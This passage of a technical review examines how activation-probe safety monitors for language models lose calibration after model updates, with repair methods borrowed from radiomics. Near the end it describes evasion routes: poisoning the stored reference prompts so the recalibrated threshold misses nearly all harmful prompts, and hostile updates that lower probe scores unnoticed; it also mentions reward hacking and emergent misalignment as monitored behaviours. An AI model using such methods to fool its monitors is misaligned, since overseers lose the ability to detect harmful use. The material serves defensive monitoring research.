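In the second row, a harmless prompt now sets off the alarm if its old score was above 2.33 − 1.3 = 1.03, and 15 percent of a bell curve lies above that point. Every prompt's score moved by the same amount, so the ranking of prompts and the AUROC are unchanged. The third row is more dangerous because the monitor has practically stopped working and the only visible sign is a drop in alarms.

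### A 1 percent threshold on real updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how far such thresholds move in practice. They trained a linear probe for harmful prompts on the older of two public models, chose the layer where it worked best, and set the threshold so that at most 1 percent of a separate set of harmless prompts reached it. Then they switched to the newer model and kept everything else fixed. Their main results cover 16 updates, two of them tested on two datasets, for a total of 18 combinations of update and dataset.

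The worst case was the step from the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruction-tuned version. False positives rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent while the AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed by more than that. These are six of the 18 cells:

| Update | False positives, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
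| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 1.1 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, which is why the first is 17.4 and not 15.12 / 1.01 = 15.)

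The first row is very close to the invented example, where the monitor gave 15 percent false positives and caught 83 percent of harmful prompts after a shift of 1.3. In the last row, the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. A downward shift of about one standard deviation would produce roughly those numbers. Anyone who looked only at the AUROC of 0.973 would have thought the monitor was working very well.

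Shire and Kim call a cell damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or at least halves. Ten cells were damaged by a rise and one by a fall. In the ten where the rate rose, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. The extra false alarms can fall where they would annoy users most. After the Mistral update, a probe at one middle layer flagged 48 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5 percent.

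When the threshold was set for 5 percent false positives instead of 1 percent, only six of the 18 cells counted as damaged. In the invented example, a shift of 1.3 multiplies a 1 percent rate by 15 but a 5 percent rate by only 7, because a bell curve falls proportionally faster farther into its tail.

Tsatsos also saw thresholds drift on a second set of prompts, which sound harmful but aren't. The original probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of them on the original models and 38 to 68 percent on distilled versions, which had been fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. The probes' AUROC on this set changed by between −0.015 and +0.042. Tsatsos used the default threshold rather than one set for a target rate, so the size of the rise isn't comparable with Shire and Kim's figures.

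### Why the two phases can't be compared

Shire and Kim ran their 18 cells in two phases. Eight of nine were damaged in the first phase and three of nine in the second. The design doesn't allow us to conclude that the first big step from a base model to a chat model is what breaks thresholds, or that later updates are mostly safe.

Phase 1 consisted almost entirely of updates from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, and the models received the bare text of each prompt. Phase 2 mostly compared chat models with later chat models or followed the steps of post-training, and its chat models received prompts in their usual chat format. The update type and the input format changed together, so either could be responsible. The probe's reading position also matters. Three cells changed class when the Phase 2 probes used the last position of the formatted prompt instead of an average over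 the user's message, though that test also chose new layers.

Some outside evidence supports the natural reading. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous paper under review, *The Base Case*, which found that a 5 percent threshold drifted less when the starting model had already been through post-training. But the 15.12 percent figure comes from a chat model reading raw text, and developers don't deploy chat models that way. I'd treat it as proof that a threshold can fail this badly, and use Phase 2 to get a rough idea of how often that happens in practice.

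The fine-tuning data also mattered. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B v0.1 on general instructions and on two safety datasets. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset that did not overlap with their test prompts, the false-positive rate was off target by a factor of about 10 on average across layers, compared with about 1.6 for general instructions. At 100 steps both factors were lower, at about 4.6 and 1.4. A developer therefore can't assume that a brief safety update is too small to affect a monitor.

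### A rate check without labels

Measuring AUROC after an update requires labelled prompts of both kinds. Shire and Kim's check uses only the harmless prompts that set the threshold in the first place. The developer runs them through both versions of the model and records the mean and standard deviation of the probe's scores, μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. With T as the threshold and Q(z) as the share of a standard bell curve above z, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

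G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the invented example, G is 0.15/0.01 = 15. The standard deviation matters because a wider spread also pushes prompts over the threshold. If the mean stayed at 0 and σ₁ rose to 1.3, the false-positive rate would go from 1 to 3.7 percent.

The same two numbers explain most of what happened in the real updates. In a prediction that Shire and Kim recorded before scoring Phase 2, the changes in mean and spread accounted for the change in false positives to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5 percent of 63 cells, compared with 73 percent for the change in mean alone. But many of those cells had barely moved, and among the 22 that had moved more, the figures were 77 and 41 percent.

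Shire and Kim compared the check with three alternatives on the Phase 1 updates, at every second layer of each model:

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

The simple count does about as well as the formula, and I'd probably start with it. Its errors are unsurprising because 1 percent of 1,000 stored prompts is only ten, and a few more or fewer can cross the threshold by chance.

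About two thirds of these cells were damaged, so the check's alarms look more reliable here than they might be elsewhere. If only one update in ten caused damage, about half of the alarms would be false. That share is tolerable when the response to an alarm is to score some additional harmless prompts.

Comparing the models' activations directly can miss a decline in the monitor's performance. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, centered kernel alignment (a similarity measure with a maximum of 1) was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the monitor's false positives tripled.

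### Two meanings of "stale"

Shire and Kim count 11 of their 18 cells as damaged, but none is stale by Duan's criteria. The counts differ because Duan tests whether the probe still ranks prompts correctly, while Shire and Kim test whether the old threshold still gives the old false-positive rate.

Each definition misses failures that the other catches. In the last row of the invented table, scores for harmful prompts fall while scores for harmless ones stay the same. The monitor would pass Shire and Kim's check because its false-positive rate is still 1 percent, even though it now catches 9 percent of harmful prompts instead of 37. Duan's criteria would flag it. Only labelled harmful prompts can reveal this kind of loss, so a developer should keep some for this purpose.

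Duan found that quantised models keep the ranking, but didn't report false positives at a frozen threshold, and Shire and Kim didn't test quantisation. Duan also reported that the share of positives caught at a 1 percent false-positive rate fell by a median of 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the probe. Keeping that rate at 1 percent after an update generally requires moving the threshold, so these drops are for a recalibrated monitor.

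The studies also disagree where they measure the same thing. The median fall in AUROC after LoRA was 0.037 for Duan and about 0.009 for Shire and Kim, who say they can't explain the difference. The choice of layers may explain part of it. Shire and Kim report the layer where the probe worked best, while Duan weights six layers equally, including some that a developer would never use. In Shire and Kim's Phase 1 updates, the AUROC fell by up to 0.106 at other layers, and by up to 0.157 when they trained the probes with a weaker penalty on large weights.

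Neither study tested a model with more than 9 billion parameters, and all the models were open. The companies that run activation monitors on their largest models train those models far longer and update them in ways that outsiders can't reproduce. Features might change less in larger models, or heavier post-training might change them more, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

### Monitors built on SAE latents

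All of these monitors are probes on raw activations. No published test seems to fix a threshold for a monitor built on SAE latents and report false positives and missed detections before and after an update, though three papers from 2026 come close.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tests the latents without a monitor, by running a frozen SAE on Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding the model's weights. Duan counted a latent as surviving if its values before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9. The share that survived was 99 percent at 8 bits, 81 percent at 7, 51 percent at 6 and 12 percent at 4. At 7 bits the model predicted text slightly better than before rounding, even though 19 percent of the latents had not survived.

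This looks much worse than the result for probes, but the rounding method was cruder than the ones developers normally use. At 4 bits, it also damaged the model's predictions. At 8 bits, latents and probes both did well. Latents that never reached high values were the most fragile. Duan counted only latents active on more than 0.1 percent of tokens, so a latent for a rare kind of dangerous request would probably be excluded.

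In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor from latents to detect reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. They trained it on two fine-tuned versions of each of three models, one trained on harmless data and one trained entirely on reward hacking. They then applied it, with a fixed threshold of 0.5, to versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, where its F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.95.

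So a latent-based monitor can work on a model it wasn't trained on. But the new models lay between the two used in training, which is an easier test than an update in a new direction. Wilhelm and colleagues also don't report false-positive rates from before and after the change.

Fine-tuning a model on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in general. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how far each fine-tuning checkpoint had moved along seven fixed directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They used this to predict whether the checkpoint had become dangerous. The monitor missed 1.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints. Versions that used SAE latents instead missed 32 to 42 percent, but that SAE was tiny, with only 256 latents.

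The seven-direction monitor's threshold also transferred poorly. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on LoRA runs. When they applied it to models whose weights had all been fine-tuned, its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold it missed more than 21 percent of the dangerous checkpoints.

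## Can drifted features be repaired without new labels?

If a new scanner or a model update only shifts a feature's values or changes their scale, unlabelled data are usually enough to correct the change. A developer can restore a monitor's false-positive rate this way. Measuring how many harmful prompts the monitor still catches requires labelled examples, but old ones are enough.

The alternative is to discard features that drift, as the filters in radiomics do. This loses whatever information the features contained, whereas correcting them keeps it but requires a good estimate of how their values changed.

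### Correcting scans with ComBat

ComBat, a method from genetics, is the usual correction in radiomics. Leguy, Mallet and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-scale radiomics in pelvic MRI for endometriosis subtyping*, give its model, here with simplified symbols:

y = α + xβ + γ + δε

Here y is one patient's value for a feature, α is the overall mean, and xβ is the effect of known characteristics (covariates) such as a diagnosis. Each site adds its own shift γ and multiplies the patient's individual deviation ε by its own factor δ. ComBat estimates these quantities and then removes the site's part:

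corrected value = (y − α − xβ − γ) / δ + α + xβ

Suppose a feature has a mean of 10, a disease raises it by 1, and scanner B adds 2 and doubles the spread. A patient with the disease measures 16 on scanner B. Subtracting the mean, the disease effect and the scanner's shift leaves 16 − 10 − 1 − 2 = 3. Halving this to undo the doubled spread gives 1.5, and adding back the mean and the disease effect gives a corrected value of 10 + 1 + 1.5 = 12.5. For a healthy patient who measures 11 on the same scanner, the corrected value is 9.5.

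The ComBat correction works only if the scans are grouped correctly, and the obvious grouping may be wrong. Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization*, tried several groupings on CT scans of 422 lung cancer patients. After they corrected for the scanner's manufacturer, the features still varied significantly with four of six acquisition settings. No significant differences remained after they corrected for the reconstruction kernel, a filter that controls how sharp the image is.

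Each site also needs enough patients. Leguy and colleagues cite recommendations of 20 to 30.

The site must also not be confounded with the outcome. If every patient on scanner B had the disease and every patient on scanner A was healthy, no calculation could separate the disease's effect of 1 from the scanner's shift of 2. Without the diagnosis as a covariate, ComBat would remove the whole difference of 3 as a scanner effect, including the 1 caused by the disease.

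Even a correct covariate may not be enough, because ComBat assumes that a scanner shifts every kind of tissue equally. *Evaluation of radiomic feature harmonization techniques for benign and malignant pulmonary nodules* tested this on lung nodules. When ComBat corrected all nodules together, 2.1 percent of features showed no detectable dependence on how the scan was made. Adding a covariate raised the share to 27.3 percent, and correcting benign and malignant nodules separately raised it to 90.9 percent. But a hospital can't correct them separately without knowing which nodules are malignant, and that is usually what the model is supposed to predict.

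### Correct or discard?

In *Post-processing steps improve generalisability and robustness of an MRI-based radiogenomic model*, Ahmadian, Bodalal and colleagues (2025) compared correcting features with selecting stable ones. They trained a logistic regression on MRI scans of 91 patients from one hospital to predict whether a throat cancer was positive for human papillomavirus (HPV). They then tested it on 157 patients from another hospital, with and without using ComBat to match the second hospital's features to the first's. They counted a feature as stable if two readers' outlines gave an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) above 0.75 and its values did not differ significantly between the first hospital's two scanning protocols.

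| Features available to the model | Number | AUROC, uncorrected | AUROC, ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,184 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Stable | 240 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Not highly correlated | 259 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Stable and not highly correlated | 77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Correction helped a lot when the model could use every feature, but very little after both kinds of feature selection. The rise from 0.64 to 0.71 is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence intervals (0.55 to 0.72 and 0.63 to 0.79) overlap. Selection also cut the final model from 53 features to 3, so some of the benefit of selection may come from less overfitting.

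Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that good selection can replace correction, which is true of the AUROC but not of the results at the model's threshold. Without ComBat, the model in the last row correctly identified 96 percent of HPV-positive cancers but only 25 percent of HPV-negative ones. With ComBat, it identified 73 and 59 percent, much closer to the 75 and 70 percent on test patients from the first hospital.

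This can happen because ComBat gave each feature one shift and one change of scale for the whole second hospital. In a logistic regression, the shifts add the same amount to every patient's score, so they can move patients across the threshold, but only the changes of scale can alter the AUROC.

ComBat can also remove scanner effects without improving predictions. In the lung cancer scans, the kernel correction reduced Lozano-Montoya and colleagues' measure of these effects from 0.276 to 0.032, but the AUROC for predicting cancer stage did not differ significantly (0.734 without correction and 0.721 with it). When they trained models on breast MRI and tested them on three outside groups of patients, correction changed the AUROC by between 0.003 and 0.021. For these tests, they fitted ComBat only to the training data, so it could not remove differences specific to the new hospitals. Ahmadian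 and colleagues used the new hospital's own scans, which may be why they saw a larger benefit.

ComBat may do harm when groups are very small. Leguy and colleagues tried to identify patients with ovarian endometriosis cysts in a dataset where many acquisition groups had between one and ten patients. With one set of features, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.68 after correction, and the best type of classifier also changed. The test set had only five patients with cysts and five without, so the fall amounts to three more of the 25 possible pairs being ranked in the wrong order. Patient clusters based on the corrected features were still strongly associated with the hospital, which is better evidence that the correction failed.

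### Mapping new activations onto old ones

A developer has an advantage over a hospital, because the same prompt can go through both versions of a model at no risk to anyone. Activation realignment uses these pairs to fit a map A from the new activations to the old ones, much like the affine maps between separately trained models. The old probe then reads the mapped activation:

score = w·(Ax′) + b

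where x′ is the activation from the updated model. Fitting the map requires no labels, only prompts that cover the kinds of input the probe will meet.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, probe, update and layer, of which 111 needed repair. Realignment repaired all 111, meaning that it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. The probes got much worse when Duan shuffled the pairs or replaced the fitted map with a random rotation, so realignment needed the correspondence between old and new activations.

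The criterion is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.60 would pass at 0.71, after regaining just over a third of its loss. Most of Duan's repairs recovered much more. The privacy probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

Realignment may work less well elsewhere. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous paper under review, *Fighting the Drift*, that reused probes across the stages of post-training in two models. Realignment closed much of the gap to a newly trained probe, but in some cases it did worse than leaving the old probe unchanged.

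Duan's two conditions don't involve a threshold. Shire and Kim kept the old threshold after realignment and counted a false-positive rate as off target if it differed from the target by more than a factor of 1.5. They tried a ridge map, which can be any matrix but is fitted with a penalty on large entries, and a Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations.

| Updates | Off target, ridge | Off target, Procrustes |
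|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The AUROC stayed high throughout, but it had been high before realignment too, so by Duan's criterion there was nothing to repair.

Shrinkage is one possible cause of the ridge map's errors. A matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 has almost 17 million entries, but 1,000 stored prompts supply only about 4 million numbers to fit them. The ridge penalty makes the problem solvable by pulling the entries towards zero, which tends to narrow the spread of the mapped scores. If scores for harmless prompts kept their mean but only 85 percent of their spread, a 1 percent false-positive rate would fall to 0.3 percent. Shire and Kim tested this explanation and got mixed results.

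After realignment with the Procrustes map, changes in the mean and spread of the probe's scores on harmless inputs accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every case. So a developer who realigns a probe this way can probably fix the remaining error by moving the threshold.

### Moving the threshold

The developer can also change only the threshold. To do this, the developer runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and sets the threshold at the score that at most 1 percent of them reach. In Shire and Kim's first phase, this returned the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases. That result was almost guaranteed, because the stored prompts and the test prompts came from the same population.

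After the Mistral update in the previous section, the new threshold brought the false-positive rate back to 1 percent, but the probe caught 35 percent of harmful prompts, down from 40 percent before the update. In most of the other cases, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

Shire and Kim also tested two repairs that can use live traffic instead of stored harmless prompts. The first, quantile transfer, keeps the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled scores, so the monitor flags the same share of traffic as before. The second, restandardisation, leaves the threshold's value unchanged but recomputes the mean and standard deviation that the probe uses to put each number in the activation on a common scale. The table covers the same nine cases.

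| Repair | Reference prompts | False-positive rate ÷ target |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Harmless | 0.98–1.02 |
| Quantile transfer | Traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98–1.09 |
| Quantile transfer | Traffic, harmful share rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12–0.31 |
| Restandardisation | Half harmful, half harmless | 1.01–1.71 |
| Restandardisation | Traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7–24.4 |

The invented bell curves from the previous section show why quantile transfer fails when attacks become more common. The monitor in that example flags 1 percent of harmless prompts and 37 percent of harmful ones, which comes to 1.36 percent of traffic if 1 percent of traffic is harmful. If the harmful share rises to 5 percent, more of the highest-scoring prompts are harmful. Quantile transfer still flags 1.36 percent of traffic, so it raises the threshold until the monitor flags 0.28 percent of harmless prompts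 and only 22 percent of harmful ones. The real probes gave very similar results, catching 21 to 23 percent of harmful prompts on the main dataset.

Restandardisation fails for a different reason. The probe's scale comes from a balanced set, whose average lies midway between harmless and harmful prompts. The average of ordinary traffic is almost the same as the average of harmless prompts, so replacing the midpoint with it raises every score. In the invented example, scores rise by 1 and about 9 percent of harmless prompts then cross the threshold. The balanced set does need labels, but the probe's original training prompts already have them and can be reused.

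Stored harmless prompts can be unreliable too. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* also found that a new threshold meets its target only if the reference prompts come from the population used to set the old one. A developer who stored short questions can't rely on them after users switch to long documents.

An attacker who can add to the stored set can do much more damage. A 1 percent threshold is set so that ten of 1,000 stored prompts reach it. If the attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those become the ten that reach it, and the new threshold is higher than every harmless prompt's score. In Shire and Kim's test, ten such prompts cut detection to between 0.6 and 1.7 percent.

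### Replacing coordinates with anchors

Bakker and Louizos avoid some of the drift by changing what the probe reads. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by the angle between its activation and each anchor's. For an activation u and an anchor's activation v, the angle is

angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

In the main version, u and v are each the activations from all layers joined into one long vector. After an update, the developer runs the anchors through the new model and keeps the same probe. The developer has to choose this method in advance, because it can't repair an ordinary probe, which doesn't take angles as input.

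Rotating the whole activation space, or multiplying every activation by the same number, leaves the angles between activations unchanged, but shifting every activation by the same vector can change them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart, but adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are about 37 degrees apart.

These probes lost less AUROC than ordinary ones after the updates in the previous section. Bakker and Louizos also set them a harder test, moving a probe to a separately trained model without using any of that model's labels:

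| Task | Anchor probe trained on the same model | Anchor probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct maths solutions | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| True answers (TruthfulQA, two choices) | 0.891 | 0.731 |

On maths, the transferred probe matched an ordinary probe trained on the target model, which had an AUROC of 0.779. On TruthfulQA, most of the loss in performance came from one model, Llama 3.2 3B, on which every transferred probe performed close to chance.

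The choice of anchors matters too. When both the model and the data changed, probes moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat had an AUROC of 0.651, compared with 0.796 for probes moved from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails. BeaverTails is a curated set of prompts, and the real conversations in Toxic-chat lie farther from the BeaverTails anchors. Bakker and Louizos don't report false-positive rates at a frozen threshold, so a developer would still need to check the threshold after each update.

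### The limits of unlabelled data

ComBat and a new threshold can both correct for an update that turns every score s into a + ks, with k positive. A threshold of a + kT then flags the same prompts as the old threshold T did. The change in the mean and spread of harmless prompts' scores is enough to estimate a and k. Realignment can also undo a rotation, but it needs the same prompts run through both models.

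None of these methods can restore a distinction the model no longer makes. If harmful and harmless prompts now produce the same activations, no map will separate them. A signal can also survive in a form the old probe can't use. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred anchor probe for correct maths solutions had an AUROC of 0.52, while a probe trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.785. Only training a new probe on labelled data recovered the signal.

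As the previous section explained, harmless prompts can't reveal such a loss, and adding unlabelled harmful prompts doesn't fully solve the problem. According to Shire and Kim, the anonymous *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* shows that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be right for every update. That result concerns probes that predict a model's errors, but the same difficulty applies here.

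Selecting stable probes also has limits. A developer with several candidate probes could keep the ones whose scores changed least in past updates, as Ahmadian and colleagues kept features that were stable across protocols. But the next update may be of a different kind, and their results suggest that the selected probes would still need a new threshold.

Running a probe on stored harmful prompts can reveal a loss of detection, because the prompts' labels stay valid when the model changes. Shire and Kim tested this check against hostile updates trained to lower a probe's scores on one category of harmful prompt. For one of three categories, three of five updates cut detection by at least 10 percentage points, even after a threshold reset, without triggering Duan's AUROC criteria or the estimated-rate check. The stored-prompt check, using 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category, detected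 all three. Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attack, and it protects only the categories it covers, and only while the attacker doesn't know the prompts.
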